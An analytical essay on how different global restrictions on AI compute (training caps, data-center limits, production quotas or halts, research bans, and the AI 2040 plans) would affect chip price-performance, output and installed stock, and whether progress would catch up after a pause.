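The controls worked best where governments had the fewest companies to supervise. The ban on EUV machines has held for seven years, and only ASML had to comply with it. AI chips pass through many distributors and data centers, and Chinese companies have repeatedly obtained or rented them despite the controls. Commercial pressure also led the US to relax its chip rules twice in 2025. This suggests that a slowdown would be easier to enforce on chipmaking tools than on finished chips.

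The controls targeted China without its agreement, so its government had strong reasons to pay for replacements and tolerate smuggling. A government that willingly joined a slowdown would have less reason to do either, and could help inspectors. The Chinese response is therefore a better guide to how a country outside an agreement would behave than to how a member would.

China also had outside help that a global restriction could remove. SMIC could buy older foreign machines, and Huawei used dies and memory from TSMC and Samsung. Chinese engineers could study each new Nvidia product and copy what worked. If production and research stopped everywhere else, a country that continued would have fewer parts to buy and no new foreign designs to copy.

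The export controls also do not test what would happen to chip research if customers disappeared everywhere at once, because TSMC and Nvidia could sell elsewhere what they could not sell to China.

A global halt could also let China catch up, because the leading chips would stop improving. Nvidia's data-center chips have improved by 62% a year. At that rate, a four-year lag leaves Huawei with chips about one-seventh as fast, even if its own chips improve just as quickly. If the leaders stopped and Huawei continued at that rate, it would catch up in four years.

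Epoch AI's memory forecast gives a more cautious estimate. If Nvidia's output and designs stayed as they were in 2026 while Chinese HBM production grew as expected, the gap in memory would be 11× or less by 2028, and Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would still be about 3×. Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone would then be at least 3% of Nvidia's, instead of 1%. Closing the rest of the gap would be harder because SMIC would still have no EUV machines, and no foreign company could legally sell it one.

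## What each kind of restriction would do to compute

Unlike the American export controls, a global slowdown could limit training runs, data centers, chip production or chip research everywhere. These limits would have very different effects on the price-performance, output and stock of chips. Whichever limit governments chose, companies would already have a stock of installed chips when it took effect.

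### The chips already in use

Suppose that output has grown 2.5× a year and that every chip works for exactly six years. If last year's output is 1, output was 0.4 the year before, 0.16 the year before that, and so on. The stock is the sum of the last six years:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 + 0.010 = 1.66

The world's stock of AI chips therefore equals about 1.66 years of production at last year's rate. If governments hold production at that rate, the stock will keep growing until it contains six years of production, or 6 / 1.66 = 3.6 times today's amount. If they stop production, the stock will shrink as chips wear out.

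| Years after the restriction | Stock if output is frozen | Stock if output stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× | 0.99× |
| 2 | 2.2× | 0.98× |
| 3 | 2.7× | 0.94× |
| 4 | 3.3× | 0.84× |
| 5 | 3.6× | 0.60× |
| 6 | 3.6× | 0 |

Under a freeze, the stock keeps growing for five years. Even a complete halt shrinks it by only 16% in four years, because few of today's chips are old. Governments that wanted less computing power within a few years would have to take existing chips out of service.

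If output grew for one more year before the freeze, the stock would level off at 9 times its current size instead of 3.6 times. Even without a delay, it would reach 5.5 times its current size if governments froze production at the rate factories had reached by the end of last year rather than at the year's total.

The largest buyers' accounts support a server life of about six years. In 2025 Alphabet depreciated its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon had just cut the period for some of its own from six years to five. But accountants estimate how long a chip will be worth using, which depends on how soon something better replaces it. Under a freeze, as in the shortage of 2026, owners would have less reason to retire old chips.

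Physical failure sets a looser limit. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and over 54 days faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faults in their memory another 72 times. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail each year. Technicians can probably repair some of them, though older chips may also fail more often. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 plan for slowing AI, believed that GPUs mostly break after about five years, but gave no source. At that 9% rate, 62% would still be working after five years.

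Restrictions would take effect more slowly if chips failed at a steady rate than if they all lasted six years. If 9% of chips failed every year and owners used the rest indefinitely, the stock would grow 4.7× in ten years under a freeze on output, and it would still be rising. Ten years after a complete halt, 39% of today's computing power would remain, compared with none under the six-year assumption. The six-year figures are therefore closer to a best case for a slowdown.

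### Training caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out one of the first detailed proposals. It would forbid AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train and regulate those above 10²¹. The upper limit is low by current standards. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach it in 28 hours.

The draft doesn't limit how many chips companies may make. Governments would only have to report where large concentrations of advanced hardware are. Besides training, the draft forbids countries to deploy, possess or use systems above the cap. Read literally, this would shut down the leading models and remove much of the demand for chips to run them.

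The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose has the same upper limit but lets people keep using existing AI. That could prevent a collapse in chip sales, since businesses would still need chips to run today's models. But some buyers are preparing for better models, and a cap would cancel those plans. Spending might stay roughly level if growing use of existing models made up for the loss, or fall sharply if investors had been counting on AI that governments no longer allowed.

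Suppose spending on chips and spending on research both stay level. The research formula of Bloom and colleagues implies that if research stops growing 7% a year, chips will go through about three-quarters as many doublings over the next ten years as they otherwise would. That would reduce the expected gain in price-performance from 6–14 times to 4–7 times. Annual output of compute would grow by the same factor, and the stock of compute would grow by 11–18 times.

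These gains would make the cap harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After a 4- to 7-fold gain, the same computing power would cost between $70,000 and $125,000. Many more people could then afford to break the rule, and a violation would use less space and electricity.

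Regulators could also build limits into the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Tamper-proof hardware would cap the number of operations, chips would need a license to keep running, and a global registry would record who owns them. The proposal would also restrict chip production through quotas, as well as training.

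Built-in limits work better when new chips quickly outnumber old ones, and production quotas slow that process. If every new chip has the limits, no old chip does, and output keeps growing 2.5× a year, chips with limits provide 94% of the world's AI computing power after three years. If governments instead hold output at its current level, the share is only 66%. A government that wanted both measures would have to modify old chips, move them to monitored sites or buy them back.

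### Data centers

Local opposition to data centers in the United States is a small test of whether restrictions stop construction or move it. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and backed the restrictions in nearly all of them.

Developers facing a local ban have strong reasons to build elsewhere. Most of the cost of an AI data center is computer equipment, which has a similar price everywhere, so moving a project changes its total cost little. A long delay is much more expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that doubling electricity prices would cost a US facility less than a one-year delay would. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. Developers can therefore accept considerably more expensive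 power in another county or country to avoid waiting a year.

According to CNAS, chips are now scarcer than sites. As long as that remains true, local bans will change where companies install chips more than how many TSMC makes. The bans could still reduce the total if they spread faster than developers could find alternatives.

A nationwide US ban would do more, at least for a while. *AI 2040* assumes that before any agreement the United States would hold about 80% of the world's AI computing power. Other countries could not quickly provide power and buildings for that much new equipment. But the order of countries could readily change. In Carnegie's ranking, India would move from fifth to second if it built a year faster.

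A worldwide cap would have a far larger effect, because chipmakers would only be replacing old chips instead of selling to a growing market. Suppose governments hold the total power of AI data centers at its current level and owners replace a sixth of their chips each year. The installed chips equal 1.66 times last year's output, so replacements would amount to 1.66 / 6, or 28%, of that output. Chip sales would fall by 72% even though nobody had to switch anything off.

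Such a fall would probably cut chip research as well. If research halved, the formula of Bloom and colleagues gives about 43% as many doublings in ten years, so price-performance would improve by a factor of 2 to 3. If energy efficiency improved at the same rate, the stock's computing power would about double within the same electricity limit.

However, owners might not wait six years to replace their chips if power is scarce, because an inefficient chip uses electricity that a better one could do more with. For example, a site that replaced all its H100s with B200s would get about 60% more computing power within the same electricity limit. Early replacement would support chip sales and push designers toward efficiency. Governments could reduce the incentive to replace chips early by capping computing power instead of electricity.

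### Chip production

A production quota needs a unit, and the unit would affect what companies design. If regulators counted chips, designers would make each one larger, as Nvidia did when it put two dies into Blackwell. Nvidia has also repeatedly designed chips to fit just under American export limits. A quota on total computing power would be harder to get around, though companies would argue about how to count low-precision arithmetic.

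A quota would also let chip prices rise while manufacturing costs fell. Buyers would bid up the price of the limited supply, so each dollar could buy less computing power, and the extra money would go to chipmakers as profit. If the quota counted chips, chipmakers would have good reason to spend that profit on faster designs, because they could sell each permitted chip for more. If it counted computing power, they would gain mainly by producing the same amount more cheaply or efficiently.

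How much manufacturing cost would fall depends on how much progress comes from experience. If experience and other causes contribute equally, as the wartime data suggest, computing power per dollar of manufacturing cost would grow 3- to 5-fold over ten years of frozen output, compared with an assumed 6- to 14-fold over ten normal years.

Some people want governments to end production. The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* argues for getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. It presents this as a way to avoid choosing between mass surveillance and letting terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* suggests destroying many existing GPUs, the fabs, the EUV machines and the equipment that makes them, then dispersing the engineers. The commenter trusts governments more with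 this than with regulating ideas because "GPUs, fabs and EUV machines are physical objects".

A strong argument for focusing on production is that inspectors can count EUV machines, which only one company makes. The main weakness of a production halt is that it hardly reduces the stock of chips for four years. Destroying chips and factories would avoid that problem, but it would be very expensive, and closing the fabs would also reduce the supply of phones and ordinary computers. If governments closed only the lines for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, memory makers could convert their lines to ordinary DRAM, but packaging companies would have more trouble finding other customers.

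### Chip research

Two versions of a treaty associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict research. The version by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would restrict work that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Article VIII of the version on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more specific about hardware, covering advances in the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

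Under the article, an international body would classify each research activity as banned or controlled, and controlled research could continue under monitoring. The effect on hardware would depend mostly on how broadly the body banned fabrication research. A broad ban would stop phone chips from improving too. A narrow ban would let phone makers keep paying for better processes, and the agreement would then rely on stopping designers from using those processes for AI.

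If a broad research ban let companies finish the chips already in development, improvements would continue for about two years and multiply price-performance by 1.4 to 1.7. If spending still grew by 10% a year, annual compute output would be about four times today's level after ten years, and the stock of compute would be 11 to 13 times as large. A research ban by itself would do little to stop large, legal projects from growing.

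Research restrictions would do much more to hinder small, secret projects than large ones. After ten years, 16 H100-equivalents would still cost around $300,000 to $350,000, compared with as little as $36,000 if price-performance had improved 14-fold. This makes research restrictions a useful addition to a training cap, because inspectors would have to look for projects with large budgets rather than anyone with $36,000 to spend.

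### Ten years under each restriction

The table compares the restrictions after ten years, with today's level as 1. Chips last six years, except at the upper end of the last row, where 9% fail each year. The ranges otherwise come from price-performance growth of 20% and 30% a year, the two rates that seemed most likely without a slowdown.

| Restriction | Price-performance | Annual output | Stock |
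|---|---|---|---|
| None, with spending up 10% a year | 6–14× | 16–36× | 32–63× |
| Training cap, with spending and research level | 4–7× | 4–7× | 11–18× |
| Worldwide cap on data-center power, with research halved | 2–3× | 0.6–0.9× | 1.8–2.4× |
| Output frozen | 3–5× (at manufacturing cost) | 1× | 3.6× |
| Research ban, with spending up 10% a year | 1.4–1.7× | about 4× | 11–13× |
| Research ban and training cap, with spending level | 1.4–1.7× | 1.4–1.7× | 5–6× |
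| AI chip production stopped | No new chips on sale | 0 | 0–0.4× |

The assumptions about spending and research are guesses, and they affect the results more than the arithmetic does. If a training cap immediately halved spending, output and stock would both be less than half as large as the table shows, because research would slow too. The figures also assume no large contribution from AI to chip research.

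Even so, the choice of restriction matters. A cap on data centers or production would slow the growth of the stock of compute much more than a training cap or a research ban would. A research ban would do the most to keep computing power expensive. The MIRI proposals combine research restrictions with a training cap. They would still let the stock grow five- or sixfold if spending stayed level, but inspectors would monitor nearly all of it.

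### The plans in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, recommends a slowdown in which computing power grows faster than it does now. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to prevent an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The agreement delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Companies must publish their research on algorithms, and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Most improvement in AI is then supposed to come from more computing power.

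*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organization Forethought, quotes the plan's growth rates for the stock of compute. The stock grows by "roughly 0.7 OOMs/year from 2030 to 2033", or about 5× a year, since an OOM is a factor of ten. From 2034 to 2040 it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs a year, or 1.3× to 2×. Forethought calculates that the stock would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

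That ten-thousandfold increase is more than 150 times the largest gain in the table above, even though the table's first row has no restriction. The main reason is that Plan A assumes AI will transform the economy. In their introduction to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that economic growth would still roughly double every year. If AI helped industry much less than that, compute would grow far more slowly under Plan A too.

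The plan controls who gets chips more than how many chips companies make. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, explains that factories could sell only to licensed customers. The US and China would inspect each other's data centers and eventually be able to halt each other's chips. These rules would hardly slow the chip industry. The same blogger guesses they would raise chip prices by a few percent. If price-performance improved by 20% a year, it would offset a 5% price increase in about three months.

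The plan estimates that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so by the stock calculation its chips now in use are equivalent to about 38 million. If inspectors missed 1.5% of these, the hidden chips would be equivalent to more than 500,000 H100s, at least five times as many as Barnett thinks a leading training run may need.

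Smuggling under the export controls suggests that finding all but 1.5% would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5× in 2026, that median was about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips at the time. But China's government had little reason to help find those chips. Under Plan A, both governments would at least have promised to search, and they could compare sales records with what inspectors found.

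Some critics of Plan A would rather restrict chips than algorithms. Forethought proposes banning the construction of new computing capacity and fabs, at least at first, and letting software improve slowly. It concedes that large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read. It argues mainly that restricting chips is easier to reverse. Governments that start by restricting chips can allow more later, whereas those that allow a huge expansion would have to destroy valuable factories and data centers to change course. A large stock of chips would also make any breakdown of the agreement more dangerous.

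A staff member of Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, favors a similar variant. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, the staff member suggests that heavy restrictions on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if governments didn't try to stop algorithmic progress.

The comment gives no calculation, but an example shows what its claim would require. Suppose dangerous AI needs the equivalent of 1,000 times the training computation of today's best models. If frozen output lets the largest training run grow 3.6× along with the stock, better algorithms must provide the remaining factor of about 280. At 3.5× a year, one estimate of recent algorithmic progress, that would take only four and a half years. For it to take 15 to 30 years, algorithms would have to improve at 15% to 30% of that speed on a logarithmic scale.

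That could happen, because researchers need large experiments to discover many algorithms and large training runs to benefit from them. Another participant in the discussion estimates that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but again gives no source. However, the example assumes that the largest project keeps the same share of the world's chips. The largest known data center has only about 4% of the computing power of the Nvidia chips now in use. A developer who gained control of a quarter of those chips could train with six times that data center's computing power without any new chips. The variant would therefore probably need a training cap as well.

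Plan S, the third possibility, is a shutdown in which nobody trains more advanced AI until there is broad agreement that it is safe. The version the AI Futures Project finds most attractive would last at least three to five years and then let AI progress much more slowly than under Plan A. Hardware would follow the same path as under a training cap if people kept running existing models and fabs stayed open, but the stock of chips would shrink if governments also closed the supply chain.

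Chipmakers would also consider how long a shutdown was likely to last. One of the plan's authors puts the risk that an agreement dissolves or loses much of its force within five years at roughly 35% to 40%. A company that believed this might keep its engineers and continue research so that it was ready when sales resumed. A shutdown that investors considered permanent would damage hardware progress more in its first year than one they considered temporary.

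### What would weaken the restrictions

Customers outside AI would keep some hardware progress going. If governments allowed research on phone and PC chips, and those customers could pay for it, fabs might follow imec's roadmap and fit about 2.6 times as much logic into the same area after ten years. To keep those processes out of AI chips, governments would have to inspect chip designs.

Consumer chips would be a poor substitute for AI chips at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A government could hardly enlist that many devices in secret. Linking them would also be extremely inefficient. Even with proper AI chips, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a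 leading model.

This protection would weaken if people owned more powerful devices. On the current trend, consumer hardware production would reach twice its 2026 level in the mid-2030s. Around then, Plan A would limit production through tradable permits or require companies to redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. Article VIII instead restricts research into training methods for consumer hardware.

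Countries that stayed outside an agreement would pose a larger problem, particularly if members stopped making chips. If Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate for six years while everyone else stopped, it would make the equivalent of 5.3 million H100s. By then, most of the world's other chips might have worn out. Scher and colleagues therefore want the US and China to lead the agreement together and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that don't join. No country outside the coalition could easily build its own supply chain.

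Hidden chips would become more important in the same way. One *AI 2040* author argues that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, when everyone else has vastly more, but might gain a lot after governments had dismantled the supply chain. The commenter who proposed dismantling it replies that spies would be more than 70% likely to find such a project. Its owners also couldn't replace broken chips, so if 9% failed each year, about 39,000 would still work after ten years.

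Better algorithms could make even that many chips more than enough. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5× a year, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 8,000 after two years and 190 after five. No plausible limit on chip production could offset gains that fast. If only a tenth of algorithmic progress were useful to small projects, the same run would still need nearly 29,000 chips after ten years, and inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding them.

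To deal with this, the treaty drafts would lower their limits over time. Miotti would have governments review the cap at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computation. But a lower cap applies to more projects, including harmless ones, and smaller projects are easier to hide. Chip restrictions can therefore cause the longest delay if governments also slow the spread of efficient algorithms, which are much harder to track than EUV machines.

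## Whether progress would catch up after a slowdown

A five-year pause delays AI by five years only if progress then resumes from where it stopped. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this with the case in which developers quickly return to the path they would have followed without a pause. The actual delay would probably fall somewhere between the two, and it depends heavily on how much computing power accumulates during the pause.

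### The overhang argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hardware overhang among 14 ways in which a pause on AI could backfire. The argument makes five claims:

1. Governments stop the development of more advanced AI.
2. Chips keep improving, and companies keep making them, at the old rate.
3. The pause ends completely and suddenly.
4. Developers can immediately use all the computing power that has accumulated.
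5. AI capability then jumps, which is more dangerous than steady progress.

The last claim assumes that people learn from each generation of AI. With steady progress, safety researchers can study a model before a stronger one replaces it, and society has time to adapt. A jump would leave both facing much stronger models, with little experience of anything in between. Bostrom adds that, in a more extreme case, a pause could last until consumer hardware can run dangerous AI and governments can no longer control it.

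Forethought quantifies the danger using an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If Plan A collapsed in 2033, after the stock of compute had grown 100-fold, an explosion that would originally have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day. But Plan A deliberately allows this growth, and most other kinds of slowdown would end with far less accumulated compute.

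### Whether hardware would keep improving

A pause limited to training would preserve most hardware growth. If governments capped training for five years while spending on chips and chip research stayed level, the stock of compute would grow 6- to 7-fold, on the same assumptions as the ten-year estimates. With no restrictions and spending rising by 10% a year, it would grow 8- to 11-fold. Under the rule Forethought uses, the 6- to 7-fold growth would make an intelligence explosion three to four times as fast. That is a serious drawback, but the speedup is much smaller than the 25-fold speedup under Plan A in 2033.

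Spending might not stay level during a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI development needs. Companies would invest less in chips, factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field. The author notes that chipmakers let a shortage develop even during a boom, and expects them to be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back.

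Several readers of the essay disagreed, noting that Nvidia built its business on video games and that demand for running existing models would keep growing during a pause on training. One thought that existing commitments would sustain hardware research for a few years, and that people would avoid the field only if they expected the pause to last much longer. Another argued that governments would realistically pause only the largest training runs, which would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

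The readers' argument is more convincing under a training cap that lets companies keep selling today's AI, while the essay's is more convincing under broader restrictions. If a cap halved spending on both chips and research, the stock would grow less than threefold in five years. If governments froze output, it would grow about 3.6-fold, and if they stopped production, it would shrink.

One reader estimated that effective training compute would jump by a factor of about 32,000 after a three-year pause. The estimate assumes that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, so a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute. It also assumes that better algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64 and that developers would spend eight times as much on a training run.

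The hardware figure is far too high. At the measured rates for AI chips, 30% to 49% a year, price-performance would improve only 2.2 to 3.3 times in three years. If algorithms kept improving 3.5× a year, as one estimate says they recently have, they would contribute a factor of 43. With the assumed growth in spending, the total increase would be roughly 750 to 1,100 times, which is still huge, but hardware would contribute the least to it. The calculation also assumes that researchers could improve algorithms just as quickly without large training runs, and that investors would become steadily more willing to fund those runs even while governments banned them.

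### Whether a pause would end suddenly

Overhang matters only if the restrictions end. AI Impacts describes several ways a cap on training could end suddenly. The cap might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country made a breakthrough.

But restrictions often last longer than planned, because the people who won them keep campaigning and the industry that opposes them has lost money and influence. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974.

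Evidence from American state referendums is more mixed. About 40% of the policies that voters decided by narrow margins were still in force after a few decades, and that share held steady for the rest of the century. An international agreement could be more fragile than a state law, because a single powerful member can wreck it by leaving.

Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent and deprive people of the benefits of advanced AI, because officials might keep deciding to wait a little longer. This risk and the risk of overhang largely exclude each other, since accumulated compute can't cause a jump if nobody is ever allowed to use it.

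Governments that chose to end a pause could lift it in stages. If the stock of compute had grown six- or sevenfold, a cap on training compute that doubled every year would spread the increase over almost three years. AI Impacts recommends planning for something like this from the start. Such a plan would not help if the agreement collapsed, so the risk of a jump comes mainly from a collapse.

### Whether developers could use the compute at once

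A developer can't always turn money into computing power quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
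| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrades to a fab | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These delays vary. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data center with over 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days. But Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power to add, on average, about a year to the delay.

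The delays matter because a pause reduces safety researchers' time with advanced models only if developers then use up the overhang faster than they would otherwise have advanced. Suppose AI would take two years to go from nearly dangerous to dangerous without a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that for researchers to lose much of that time, developers would have to exploit the accumulated compute within months of the pause ending. They probably couldn't do that so quickly if they needed new data centers.

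After a training cap, though, much of the compute would already be installed in data centers and running older models. Developers could switch their own chips to training without building anything. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reports that OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale when it closed its video service Sora to free computing power for other uses. Developers that needed more chips than they owned would have to outbid the businesses using them. A training cap therefore creates the largest usable overhang, much larger than a halt to data center construction does.

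The current chip shortage makes a sudden jump harder. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) uses "overhang" to mean spare resources that a new technology can take over, rather than the result of a pause. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI chips. The essay says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That implies a doubling about every five months, somewhat faster than the essay's current rate of every seven months.

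Little spare manufacturing capacity remains. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's DRAM production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. After a pause, developers therefore could not count on another 1,000-fold expansion by taking capacity from other industries.

The shortage doesn't rule out an overhang, because unmet demand for existing AI would keep chipmakers busy during a training cap. A longer and broader pause might recreate some of the old slack, because if AI companies stopped buying, fabs would make more chips for phones and PCs and could switch that capacity back to AI afterwards.

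Even with enough chips, developers might not be able to use them well. AI Impacts argues that a very large training run goes better if the developer has recently completed one a tenth as large. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and data about how people use AI, which help developers build the next ones, and a pause would interrupt all of these. The size of the chip overhang is therefore an upper limit on how much progress hardware alone could restore.

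### What happened to other technologies

In 2023 a researcher looked for overhang in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The graphs came from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on cost and production, and from 21 case studies of unusually sudden progress. The researcher counted a case as overhang only if something outside the technology interrupted its progress, an important input kept improving, and the technology then advanced quickly toward its old trend.

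The closest match was the land speed record. Cars got steadily faster until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Nobody set another record until 1947, and progress remained slow until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but these engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They nearly reached the trend of the 1920s and 1930s before progress paused again.

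Progress in two other technologies also slowed and then sped up, but nobody had stopped either one from outside, so neither shows what happens after a ban. The performance of fiber-optic cables stalled and then jumped back to its old trend because moving from the third generation to the fourth required three changes at once, while earlier generations had mostly needed only one. The energy of particle accelerators rose in bursts as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

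The researcher also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became much more efficient in those years, so brewers and distillers might have returned with far lower costs. No consistent price data cover the period, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in prices.

Nuclear power shows that progress can reverse under restrictions. The cost of building American reactors fell in the 1960s and then rose dramatically. One researcher blames tighter safety rules. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs to a tenth of today's, back to 1960s levels. They don't expect costs to return to the old trend, which would make a reactor about a million times cheaper than today.

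This comparison isn't a direct test, because the United States never fully lifted the rules. The trend is also based only on reactors from 1963 to 1966, and few people would expect costs to keep falling that steeply for 60 years under any rules. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that a restricted industry keeps its past gains. Wright's law could not have predicted the loss of those gains, because under it costs never rise.

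Readers suggested warships as another example of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely stopped battleship construction until the mid-1930s, while aircraft kept improving. By one set of figures, the US Navy then grew from 2.0 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945, and aircraft carriers became a much larger part of it. The researcher found the data too unreliable to use, with some errors as large as a factor of ten. A naval historian objected that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, even without the treaty. The example still shows how fast governments can expand production when they feel threatened, which would matter if an AI agreement ended in a crisis.

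The search is moderately good evidence against full catch-up. Hard disk prices also never returned to their old trend after the Thai floods, though mostly for other reasons. But the researcher found few cases where something external had clearly stopped a technology, so overhang had few opportunities to appear.

The main objection is that AI may be held back by a lack of compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. A reader on the AI Impacts blog argued that most technologies are instead held back by research into the technology itself, so cheaper inputs wouldn't produce a jump.

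The strength of this objection again depends on who pays for the input. Air forces and airlines paid for better jet engines, and racing cars made up almost none of the market. AI probably provides at least a third of TSMC's revenue from advanced chips, so a ban that removed all AI customers would slow hardware progress, whereas the war never slowed progress in jet engines. Under a training cap, however, companies running existing AI could pay for better chips as airlines paid for better engines, and chips would keep improving until developers were free to use them.

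### How fast the industry could be rebuilt

If governments closed fabs instead of only capping training, compute would be scarce after the slowdown. How long it stayed scarce would depend on what they had left standing:

| What remains | Work needed before advanced production resumes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs, machines and staff | Restart idle lines | Months |
| Fab buildings and ASML | Order and install machines, then reduce defects | 2 years |
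| ASML but no fabs | Get permits, build fabs and equip them | 4–5 years |
| Neither fabs nor ASML | Rebuild the machine maker and its suppliers, then equip fabs | 7–12 years |

The two middle rows use Epoch AI's estimates. The two-year figure includes 12 to 18 months to get the machines. In the United States, constructing a new fab took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020, and permits can add years to that. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

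The other two rows are much less certain. Western Digital restarted production within weeks of the Thai floods, but chip fabs are harder to run than drive factories, and engineers might leave during a long closure. The last row assumes that a new EUV manufacturer would need five to ten years, and that equipping fabs would then take another two.

EUV took more than 30 years to get from the first experiments to commercial products. People rebuilding ASML would know which design worked and could hire some of its former engineers, so they should be much faster. But China's slow progress toward its own EUV machines suggests a limit to how much it helps to know that a design works.

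If a slowdown dispersed chipmaking teams, some of their know-how might be lost. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* claims that no individual employee knows how to make TSMC's chips and that only the company as a team can do it. It says this is why Chinese industrial espionage has failed to reproduce TSMC's methods, despite succeeding in other industries. The claim is plausible, since fabs depend on thousands of process settings that engineers tune together. But the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has also lacked EUV machines, so its slow progress is weak evidence that missing know-how is the obstacle.

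Some of this knowledge also becomes obsolete quickly, since experience with one generation of memory chips often doesn't carry over to the next. Engineers have to relearn a good deal with every new process, so a reassembled team might not be as far behind as the claim suggests. Samsung and Intel are only a few years behind TSMC, so they could also help if governments hadn't closed them too.

Reaching the old level of output would take longer than making the first chips. ASML expected to make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. If governments had destroyed the existing machines, ASML would need almost 11 years at that rate to build 700, the number fabs will have by 2031 according to one forecast. A new manufacturer would presumably start more slowly.

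### Dismantling chip production

These delays are the main argument for dismantling the industry instead of just closing it. An agreement that leaves fabs idle protects people only while it lasts, since members could restart production within months of leaving. If governments dismantled the fabs and ASML, the slowdown would continue after the agreement collapsed. If the agreement lasted five years and rebuilding took another 7 to 12, former members would have no new advanced chips for 12 to 17 years. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, between a fifth and a third of today's stock would still work by then.

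Plan A relies on a threat that if one country breaks the agreement, its rival will destroy its data centers. Forethought argues that the rival would also have to destroy the fabs and the robots that could build new ones, or the first country could quickly replace what it had lost. It doubts that governments would carry out such a costly threat. If the fabs were dismantled in advance, the agreement would not depend on leaders being willing to destroy them in a crisis.

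Supporters also see hardware as easier to control than ideas. *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls it "the only physical choke point". *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes that governments buy out the companies, pay generously for chips that people hand in, and watch former industry employees so they don't restart in secret.

Estimates of how much time this would gain vary widely. In an online discussion of a hardware moratorium, one forecaster used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of freezing the compute used for experiments and training. In the model, a freeze at the start of 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate coding from 2030 to 2039. If the freeze began two years later, the same AI would arrive in March 2031. Another participant thought that existing chips were enough for superhuman AI and that ending production would make its development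 take only 1.3 to 3 times as long.

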